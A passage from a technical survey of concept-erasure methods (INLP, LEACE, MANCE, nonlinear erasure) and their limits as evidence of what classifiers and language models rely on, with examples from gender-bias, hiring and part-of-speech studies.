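An alternative is to edit the vectors and leave the names and pronouns in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this with INLP on word counts, averaged FastText word vectors, and BERT's representations. After the projection, they retrained the layer that predicts occupations. *LEACE* later repeated the test on BERT. Both studies summarise the gaps across all occupations by taking their root mean square.

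| Edit and input | Occupation accuracy | Average gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts, retrained | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| INLP, FastText, retrained | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| INLP, BERT, retrained | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
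| LEACE, BERT, refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | not given |

With FastText vectors, INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425, compared with 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the text. The projection therefore removed more than the explicit markers of gender.

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) compares three methods that also try to stop nonlinear probes from predicting gender. New classifiers trained on unedited BERT vectors had an average gap of 0.164 and an accuracy of 80.0%. Editing the vectors with a method called KRaM reduced the gap to 0.056, but accuracy fell to 51.2%. With Saillenfest's own method, the gap was 0.091 and the accuracy 70.2%. LEACE lowered accuracy by only two points, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain most of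 its effect.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), occupation alone predicts a person's gender in this dataset with 62% accuracy. If the edited vectors still identified everyone's occupation perfectly, they would also reveal gender that often. Lower accuracy after removal is weak evidence that the classifier used gender to recognise occupations, since the edit may have deleted information about the occupations themselves.

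Removing a concept reduces accuracy more when the concept is more strongly correlated with the label. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed race from a classifier that judged the sentiment of tweets. When each sentiment class contained equal numbers of tweets in African American and Standard American English, accuracy fell by one point. When the split was 80 to 20 in one class and 20 to 80 in the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

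### The old classifier and a new one

The most informative result in the table is the difference between the two LEACE rows. *LEACE* describes the classifier in the first row as fitted to the edited vectors but reports refitting as a separate step, so that row presumably shows the original classifier applied to edited vectors. With that classifier, the gap fell by more than half. When Belrose and colleagues refitted it, accuracy recovered slightly, but about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared.

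The first of these figures indicates how much the existing classifier's gap depended on the information that LEACE deleted. With the classifier's weights fixed, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, which suggests that a large part of it did. The second figure comes from a new classifier trained on the edited vectors. Its gap of 0.158 shows that these vectors still contain features that help to predict occupations and also differ between women and men. Training gives such features whatever weight improves accuracy, even if the old classifier had ignored them.

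LEACE leaves such features because it equalises the average vectors of women and men over all biographies, not within each occupation. INLP left less for a new classifier to use, probably because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on the biographies of a single occupation. They also ran 300 rounds on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which lowered accuracy by almost six points.

Confusing the questions can lead to two mistakes. Someone might read the gap of 0.158 as evidence that the original classifier hardly relied on gender, but the INLP results don't isolate that reliance, because both the vectors and the refitted classifier's weights changed. Someone might also read the gap of 0.084 as a guarantee that the edited vectors are safe to share, but others could use them to train a classifier with a much larger gap.

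The estimate of what the old classifier relied on also depends more on the projection method than the result after refitting does. Another projection that deletes the same directions could give a different estimate, but the proof by Holstege and colleagues implies that refitting the classifier would remove most of the difference.

### Hiring decisions by large language models

A large language model that screens job applicants takes in a résumé and outputs whether to interview the candidate, usually with no separate occupation classifier to refit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such models on 111 real résumés from information technology. They gave each résumé names that suggested the candidate was Black or White and female or male, then compared how often the models recommended an interview.

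With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested showed race and gender differences of less than two percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture brought the bias back. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the differences reached 12 points, or 15 with particular wordings of the warning, and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations of their decisions, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signals changed.

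The direction of the bias depends on the model and the test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 points. Later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the four open models at every layer and every token. They did this separately for race and gender:

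1. Run the model on a different set of invented decision scenarios and average its vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$.
3. In every new vector, set the component along $u$ to $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

For one concept, the edit is

$$\tilde h = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u$$

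Deleting the direction would set the component to zero rather than to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 50 and 52, the midpoint would be 51, while zero would be far from both. This difference mattered in early tests, where deletion left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every case, and typically to below 1. The table shows its other effects. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the interview rates are for prompts with the added company details.

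| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. This probably doesn't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. With Meta's company details, and averaged over the different warnings, the racial gap was at most 11 points in any of the four open models, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would increase the average rate by about half the sum of the two gaps, or at most about 11 points. The edit probably also made this model more willing to recommend candidates in general.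 Editing random directions in the same way would help to show why.

The edit also doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the concept. Linear guardedness requires deleting the direction between the two group averages, but dividing by the standard deviations changes that direction. If the averages differ by $(2, 2)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the edit leaves a difference of $(-0.4, 0.8)$, which a linear probe could still detect. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not to erase the concepts completely, and their results support that narrower claim.

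Some of these edits transfer to new prompts better than others. Karvonen and Marks report that in 2025 Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias in two smaller models by erasing a set of race directions, but found that the edit worked poorly with other prompts. Karvonen and Marks derived their own directions from invented scenarios, and these still worked on real résumés.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used the same résumés to look for bias that does not appear in the decisions. They added and subtracted a direction for expertise rather than removing a concept. They found this direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Adding it to the vectors of Gemma-2 2B raised the model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. In the models they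 tested, candidates' expertise scores differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The intervention shows that a large change along this direction can alter decisions, but the differences between groups may be too small to do so, or other features may offset them.

### Gender or its markers

All these experiments need labels, which determine what information is removed. Bias in Bios labels gender by whether a biography uses "she" or "he". De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither category. Karvonen and Marks likewise use only two genders and two races, so their results do not show whether the edit would produce fair decisions for anyone else.

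A projection fitted to such labels removes whatever predicts them. Ravfogel and colleagues could see this in the classifier that used word counts, because it gives each word its own weight. INLP changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" most, but the list of most-changed words also included some with no obvious connection to gender. Some of these may have correlated with gender only by accident in the data.

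Other words are harder to classify. "Husband" doesn't describe someone's work, so a classifier that uses it to recognise nurses is using a substitute for gender. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that women and men may specialise in different areas of the same profession. If more female than male surgeons in the data operate on children, a word like "paediatric" predicts gender and is also legitimate evidence that someone is a surgeon. The projection cannot distinguish these cases because it receives only the vectors and the gender labels.

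Swapping the pronouns in a biography is a narrower test. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this, after deleting first names, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. One of the clearest patterns involved male paralegals whom the classifier had mistaken for attorneys, the same pair of occupations for which Jacovi and colleagues later found the largest effect of gender. The test shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, which would require also changing everything else that correlates with gender.

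The results of hiring experiments also depend on which markers they include. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés with male and female names. All five favoured women, and deleting the name removed nearly the whole effect, partly because the names were what distinguished the candidates. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) instead added other cues, such as languages and hobbies, to anonymised résumés. They found that models could infer ethnicity from languages and used hobbies and activities to infer gender, and that such cues could affect who got shortlisted.

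Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that a removed direction can represent more than names. They added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Editing the race direction greatly reduced this preference, even though the direction came from scenarios without these colleges. A direction that only detected names should not have had this effect. But a college also signals prestige and other things besides race, and the result doesn't separate race from everything the models associate with it.

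More specific labels can sometimes divide the concept further. Holstege and colleagues distinguished the stereotypes attached to an occupation, such as "plumber", from gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "waitress". They gave Llama models the beginnings of sentences about people in these occupations and measured how strongly each kind of gender affected the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, a one-point increase in an occupation's score for male stereotypes multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, while the same increase in its score for male meaning multiplied them by 19.02. After they removed the stereotype scores with LEACE, these figures fell to 0.88 and 7.68. The edit eliminated the male stereotype effect but also weakened the effect of male meaning.

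Their own projection, which also preserves the covariance with the scores for meaning, kept the second figure at 13.43. But it raised the effect of meaning well above its original level in the two Llama 2 models, from 15.71 to 24.27 in the smaller one. A model's behaviour after the edit therefore does not directly show how much it relied on either kind of gender before.

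## Why unchanged predictions do not show that a concept is unused

Unchanged predictions can show that a model did not rely on a concept only if the edit meant to remove the concept actually removed it. The usual check is to train new linear probes on the edited vectors, but these probes can fail to find the concept even when it is still there.

Sometimes the removal is incomplete even for linear probes, because a projection fitted to one sample works less well on new data. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted LEACE to 120 examples at a time to remove traits such as sycophancy and humour from the representations of three language models. On new questions, the average accuracy of new linear probes fell from 89.3% to 66.3%, still above the 50% expected by chance. A larger sample would reduce this error.

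Even with more data, linear removal can leave a concept that nonlinear probes can detect. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, removed gender from GloVe word vectors with INLP and RLACE. A linear classifier then scored 55% and 54%, close to chance, but a nonlinear one still scored 94% and 93%. A transformer's attention and feed-forward modules are also nonlinear, so the layers after an edit may recover a concept that linear probes cannot.

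### What a softmax output can reveal

If the edit comes after the last layer, only the output layer follows, and it computes each logit linearly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, in models with more than two outputs, such a layer can still recover a concept that linear probes no longer find. The original papers on INLP and amnesic probing implied that it could not.

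They start from a measure of how much a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can learn about the concept $Z$ from a representation $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H(Z) - \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z \mid h)\big]$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is the cross-entropy loss of the best constant guess, and the other term is the lowest loss that any probe in the family can reach. A representation is *log-linearly guarded* if the difference is close to zero when $\mathcal{V}$ contains all log-linear models (logistic and softmax regressions). If the difference is exactly zero, the class means are equal, which is the same condition as linear guardedness.

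The result depends on the choice of probe family $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, the measure would equal mutual information, which no later computation can increase. With a limited family, a later step can increase the measure by converting information that the probes cannot extract into a form that they can.

To see how this produces a misleading result, suppose a representation has three coordinates. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. A word is plural if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and singular if they differ. The third coordinate encodes number directly, as 1 for plural and $-1$ for singular. The output layer chooses among four words with the weight vectors $(3, 3, 0)$, $(-3, 3, 0)$, $(-3, -3, 0)$ and $(3, -3, 0)$, so the third coordinate does not affect the choice.

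A linear probe can predict grammatical number from the third coordinate without error. LEACE deletes only that coordinate, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same averages for plural and singular words. New linear probes then fail, but the model's predictions do not change. Even so, the output layer may still use number.

But when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the four logits are 6, 0, $-6$ and 0, and the first word has a probability of 99.5%. Each of the other three combinations makes a different word the most likely. The first and third words appear only for plural inputs, and the second and fourth only for singular ones. A second classifier can therefore always identify the input as plural or singular from the model's chosen word alone. Each logit has the same average for plural and singular inputs, but which of the four is highest depends on several linear boundaries.

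With two outputs there is only one boundary. If a second classifier could predict the concept from which output the model predicted, the two classifiers together would form a linear probe for the concept, which guardedness rules out. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for simplified probes that give one fixed probability on each side of the boundary. Ordinary linear guardedness is not quite enough, since in the earlier example with outliers a simple threshold was right for 18 of 20 words even though the class means were equal.

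A related result uses accuracy instead of loss. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear probe beats guessing by more than one percentage point. Then a classifier with two outputs predicts each output at rates that differ by at most two percentage points between the two values.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested these predictions on BERT's vectors for biographies, after removing gender with RLACE. When they trained classifiers to distinguish two occupations, the predicted occupation revealed very little about gender. To find the worst case, they then trained classifiers with more outputs to reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight outputs were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These outputs were arbitrary labels rather than occupations, so the experiment shows that a softmax layer can recover the concept but doesn't show that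 ordinary classifiers do.

The reruns of amnesic probing suggest that ordinary language models do something similar. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed coarse part of speech with LEACE, BERT still predicted 90% of unmasked words correctly. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a correct prediction nearly always reveals the category the edit was meant to remove. The small fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT barely needs part of speech. The output layer may have used part-of-speech information that remained in the edited vectors in a form linear probes don't detect.

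A contrast between one fact and one foil is partly protected from this problem because it involves only two outputs. However, researchers usually measure the contrast on inputs for which the model predicted the fact, and a concept that linear probes cannot detect in a whole dataset may be easy to detect in part of it.

### Equal averages that hide differences

Suppose a dataset contains 100 surgeons, of whom 20 are women, and 100 nurses, of whom 80 are women. Each person's representation is $(T, Z)$, where $T$ is 1 for surgeons and $-1$ for nurses, and $Z$ is 1 for women and $-1$ for men. The covariance between the representation and gender is $(-0.6, 1)$, where the first entry is negative because fewer women than men are surgeons. LEACE subtracts $Z$ times this vector from each representation, which leaves $(T + 0.6Z,\ 0)$.

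| Group | People | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 20 | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeons | 80 | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Female nurses | 80 | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0) |
| Male nurses | 20 | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, 0) |

The averages for women and men are now both $(0, 0)$, so a linear probe trained on all 200 people learns nothing about gender. A classifier that predicts "surgeon" when the first coordinate is positive makes the same predictions as before. Yet among surgeons, the first coordinate is 1.6 for every woman and 0.4 for every man, and the nurses are just as easy to separate by gender. The edit has added gender to a coordinate that previously contained only occupation.

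He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this *conditional leakage* and prove that it is often unavoidable. Let $q$ be the share of surgeons, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the shares of women among surgeons and nurses. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean edited vectors of the two occupations, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances with gender within each. If the overall covariance with gender is zero, then

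$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the occupations have equal shares of women or equal mean vectors. If gender and occupation are associated and the edited vectors still separate the occupations linearly, at least one occupation must retain a linear difference between women and men. No linear projection avoids this, so SPLINCE has the same problem as LEACE.

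Even perfect nonlinear removal can leave a concept recoverable when the edited vector is combined with other information. Suppose gender and occupation are independent fair coin flips, and the edited vector records only whether the two flips match. No probe can predict gender from this vector better than chance, but anyone who also knows the occupation can work it out.

He and colleagues measured the effect on images, starting with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They scored each probe by how often it ranked an image with a tube above one without, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the projection. On new images, with comparisons limited to patients with the same diagnosis, the best probes scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before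 the edit.

Most of this leakage was nonlinear. A linear probe that also received the diagnosis scored 0.606. Part of the linear leakage came from fitting the projection on a limited sample, but linear probes remained slightly above chance when He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they tested. The proof applies equally to text and images, though the size of the effect could be different in language models.

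They also propose a version of LEACE that removes the covariance with the concept within each class of the task. In the example with surgeons and nurses, it produces $(T, -0.6T)$, which contains no information about gender beyond what the occupation provides. However, a linear probe can again predict gender from occupation across the whole dataset. This version also requires choosing the classes in advance, which is easy for an X-ray classifier but harder for a model that predicts the next word in any text.

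Conditional leakage matters for a causal test because a model's later layers often have access to the other information needed to recover the removed concept. For example, an edited vector may contain only a mixture of occupation and gender, but if another token reveals the occupation, later layers could use it to work out the gender. However, the model's weights are fixed and were not trained on this particular mixture. Leakage therefore shows that gender is still available after the edit, but not that the model uses it.

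### Recovery by later layers

A model may also rebuild a concept after a successful linear removal. In the four-word example, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or $-1$, the sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$ is 2 for plural words and 0 for singular ones. A feed-forward module can compute this sum with two hidden units and add the result to the vector. A linear probe on the next layer will then detect grammatical number again.

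Elazar and colleagues looked for such recovery in BERT by removing a property from one layer and training new probes on each layer after it. When they removed part of speech from an early layer, later layers recovered much of it, but they recovered less when the removal came later in the network. An early edit can therefore have little effect on the output even if the model relies on the concept. Concept scrubbing limits recovery by repeating the edit at every layer, but the nonlinear modules within a layer can still compute the concept and use it before the next edit.

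The model may also recover a removed concept from other tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that has processed "keys" may have copied its number to the vectors for "to" or "cabinet". If we remove number only from the vector for "keys", attention can still bring it to the position where the model chooses between "is" and "are". Removing number from every token's vector prevents this, provided that the edit works on all of them.

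Models can also compensate when a component stops working, which researchers call *self-repair*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Disabling all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads took over. A researcher who saw only the predictions might have concluded that the three heads hardly mattered.

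*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models from several families compensate for disabled attention heads, although the compensation was usually incomplete and varied between inputs. Part of it occurred because a model rescales its final vector to a standard size before the output layer. If deleting one contribution shortens the vector, rescaling enlarges the others. These experiments did not remove concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about concept removal. But the same rescaling follows any edit that shortens the vector, so it can offset part of a concept's deletion without the concept reappearing anywhere.

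### Use before the edit

Removing a concept after the last layer ensures that no later layer can recover it, but does not undo anything the model did with the concept earlier.

Jacovi and colleagues tried to remove negation from the last layer of their inference model, with inconclusive results. Yet their tests with rewritten hypotheses had shown that negation moves the model towards contradiction. An earlier layer may have already shifted the vector in a direction that favours contradiction when the sentence contained "not". If so, the output layer can use that direction alone, and removing the information about whether the sentence contained a negation may change the prediction very little.

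The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. In the MultiNLI data, the model classified 60.7% of examples with a negated hypothesis as contradictions, so a projection that removes negation may also remove some of the evidence for contradiction. A change in the predictions would then be as hard to interpret as no change.

Jacovi and colleagues note that unchanged predictions can only indicate that the final layer did not use the concept, since an earlier layer may have used it. Even the claim about the final layer is too strong, because a softmax output can use a concept in a form that INLP does not remove.

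### Erasing a concept from nonlinear probes

One response to these problems is to remove the concept so thoroughly that nonlinear probes fail too. This requires the whole distribution of edited vectors, not just its mean, to be the same for every value of the concept.

Iskander and colleagues extend INLP to nonlinear probes. They train a small neural network to predict the concept, then move each vector approximately onto the network's decision boundary, where it gives the concept's values equal probability. They repeat this with new networks. If the probe is linear, each step is the same as in INLP. On the GloVe words, a nonlinear classifier's accuracy was 94% after INLP and 70% after their method, which is still well above chance.

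Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead compare the distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the edited vectors of two classes, $x$ and $y$, as similar as possible, according to

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

The function $k$ measures similarity and is high for nearby vectors and close to zero for distant ones. The distance is positive if vectors are on average more similar to members of their own class than to members of the other. With a suitable $k$, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best results came from applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first.

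Obliviator, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, introduced, does not restrict itself to projections. It relies on a measure of dependence called HSIC, which extends covariance from linear functions of a vector to a large family of smooth nonlinear functions. With a suitable family, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

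1. Train a neural network to transform the vectors so that their dependence on the concept falls, while they stay as dependent as possible on the original vectors and, if available, on the task labels.
2. Find functions of the new vectors that preserve the most information about the originals but have zero covariance with the concept, and use the values of these functions as the input to the next round.

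The most recent method, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), uses an autoencoder. An encoder turns the vector into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code and the concept label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any dependence between the code and the concept, again measured by HSIC. Because the decoder receives the label, the code can omit the label and still contain everything else.

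Simai and colleagues prove that this removes the concept and nothing else if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the code is fully independent of the concept. They also assume that the rest of the information in the vector is independent of the concept. Real biographies violate that assumption because occupation and gender are correlated.

The table compares these methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Chance accuracy for predicting gender is about 53.5%. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The others come from Simai and colleagues, who report each method's trade-off at a similar level of leakage.

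| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder loses the least information about occupations, even though its training does not use occupation labels. It also beat Obliviator's best results with vectors from GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models, but only by about five to seven points, compared with 13 for BERT. LEOPARD has a serious drawback for a causal test, because keeping 150 dimensions means deleting 618, about as many as INLP deleted in the experiments where random deletion also ruined the model.

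How complete a removal looks still depends on the probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger reported that KRaM brought gender accuracy within three points of chance. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and other earlier methods on the same kind of vectors, and found that even the best left gender accuracy eight points above chance. Across their main experiments with BERT, these gaps ranged from 8 to 14 points. They tried several nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy, which may explain the difference.

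### Staying close to ordinary vectors

Strong nonlinear edits can move a vector into a region where the model never produces one, and can damage other information in the vector. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to prevent this in *MANCE*. They assume that the vectors a model computes for natural text lie near a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension than the full space. Their *manifold constraint hypothesis* is that, among edits that remove the target concept equally well, those that stay along this surface preserve other concepts better than those that leave it.

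MANCE works in small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction in which each vector would have to move to change the probe's answer most quickly.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and use the main directions in which they differ as a flat approximation of the surface.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along this approximation, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
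4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a small fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method repeats these steps and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and an edit that reduces differences in how the two classes vary around their means.

Avitan and colleagues removed gender, sycophancy or safety from the text representations of 13 language models and measured the damage to one related concept in each case. The next table shows how far above chance a nonlinear probe could still predict the removed concept when the edit was allowed to lower accuracy on the related concept by at most three points. Not every method could meet this limit in all 39 combinations of model and concept.

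| Method | Accuracy above chance, in points | Combinations within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 |

The fourth row supports the hypothesis, since it keeps the other parts of the method but lets vectors move in any direction. The comparison is imperfect because that version also uses one step size for all vectors. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues selected the round with the least leakage, apparently on the same test data that they report, which would make the results look somewhat better than they are. MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was clearest for gender. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none.

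A causal test also requires putting the edited vector back into the model. MANCE and LEOPARD produce vectors of the original size in the original space. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions, so the next layer may not be able to process it. The model can't process the autoencoder's code either, and the decoder needs a value for the concept before it can turn that code back into a usable vector. Avitan and colleagues measured what probes could learn from their edited vectors, not what language models predict from them, so MANCE is still untested as a way to find out which concepts a model uses.

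### Erasure against the layers that follow

Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that nonlinear erasure is intractable in general. MANCE and the autoencoder do not refute this, because they have prevented particular probes from recovering the concept on particular datasets, and a different probe might still recover it.

However, an edit does not have to hide the concept from every possible probe to support a causal claim, because information that the rest of the model cannot read cannot affect its predictions. For privacy and fairness, Ravfogel and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the edit with a specific adversary in mind. In a test of what a model relies on, the adversary is the part of the model after the edit, whose weights are known and fixed.

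This makes an edit after the last layer the easiest case to check. Researchers can train a second classifier to predict the concept from the model's output probabilities on the edited vectors. If a flexible classifier with plenty of data fails, the concept is probably not reaching the output. If it succeeds, the edit may have left the concept in a form that the output layer can use, though the output might instead reveal the concept through something correlated with it. In the four-word example, the second classifier would succeed even though every linear probe on the edited vectors had failed.

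After an edit at an earlier layer, researchers can train probes on each later layer, as Elazar and colleagues did, to detect whether the model rebuilds the concept. A rebuilt concept may not affect the prediction, so testing whether it does requires another intervention at the layer where it reappears.

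## Why changed predictions do not show that a concept is used

If an edit removes something besides the concept, a model's predictions can change even though the model never used the concept. This is a risk whenever the concept correlates with other features, as gender does with occupation and negation with contradiction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP damages such features even when the concept is as easy to isolate as possible.

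### A probe that borrows other features

A probe will naturally use a correlated feature if this makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may do so even when it gains no accuracy at all. Their proof assumes that:

- The representation has separate coordinates for the concept and for the model's main task, such as recognising occupations.
- The concept's own coordinates are enough for a linear probe to predict the concept without error.
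- For the examples closest to that probe's boundary, the task's coordinates also separate the values of the concept.

The correlation therefore only has to hold for a few examples near the boundary, and may be absent from the dataset as a whole. The proof also assumes a probe that maximizes the gap between the classes, as the support vector machine in INLP does. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary when trained long enough on separable data.

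An invented example with four equally common kinds of biography shows how this happens. Each biography has two coordinates. The first is 1 for surgeons and $-1$ for nurses. The second is positive for women and negative for men, and is farther from zero when the text makes the person's gender clearer.

| Biography | Representation | Occupation score before INLP | Occupation score after one round |
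|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Female nurse | (−1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| Male nurse | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Male surgeon | (1, −3) | 1 | 2 |

A probe that uses only the second coordinate predicts gender without error. The examples closest to its boundary are the female surgeons and male nurses, at a distance of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates is just as accurate, but all four groups are about 1.41 from its boundary. Training therefore produces the second probe, which gives occupation as much weight as gender.

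The general proof works the same way. Tilting the probe slightly towards the task's coordinates moves the nearest examples further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough tilt does not bring them as close as the nearest ones were. Some tilt therefore always widens the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

INLP then deletes the direction $(1, 1)$, which replaces the first coordinate with half the difference between the two coordinates. Suppose an occupation classifier uses the first coordinate as its score and predicts "surgeon" if the score is positive. The classifier doesn't use gender, but after the edit it can no longer classify female surgeons or male nurses. A new surgeon's biography at $(1, 2)$ goes from a score of 1 to $-0.5$, so the classifier predicts "nurse". In amnesic probing, this loss of accuracy would count as evidence that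 the classifier relied on gender.

Further rounds can't repair the damage. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes the two kinds of features irreversibly, and that later projections keep shortening the vectors, which may reach zero after enough rounds. In the example, a new probe can still identify the gender of female nurses and male surgeons, so INLP runs a second round and moves every biography to $(0, 0)$. If a probe gave the concept's own coordinates no weight, the first round would damage the task's features and leave the concept unchanged.

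### Classifiers that had no reason to use the concept

Kumar and colleagues also ran INLP on real classifiers, for which the assumptions of the proof need not hold. To get classifiers that did not use the concept, they trained each one on examples that all had the same value for it. This method is sensible, but it does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore the concept when it later varies, because the training neither rewards nor penalizes using it.

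They then varied how often the concept label matched the task label in the data for INLP, where 50% means no correlation. There were four tasks:

| Task | Concept removed | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% at every level of correlation |
| Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? (MultiNLI) | Negation words | Chance at every level except no correlation |
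| Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% if the labels correlate |
| Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% if the labels correlate |

The classifiers' weights stayed fixed throughout. In the number-word task, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy from the relevant features alone, but INLP eventually destroyed its performance, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger.

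One can measure how much INLP's probes depended on the task's features by testing them on examples where the usual correlation breaks down. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy on these examples and $A^*$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the correlation, the *spuriousness score* is

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

During the early rounds on the number-word data, this score rose almost to its maximum of 1. At that point the probes were wrong about nearly all the examples that broke the pattern, so they must have been predicting sentence length mainly from whether the sentence contained a number word.

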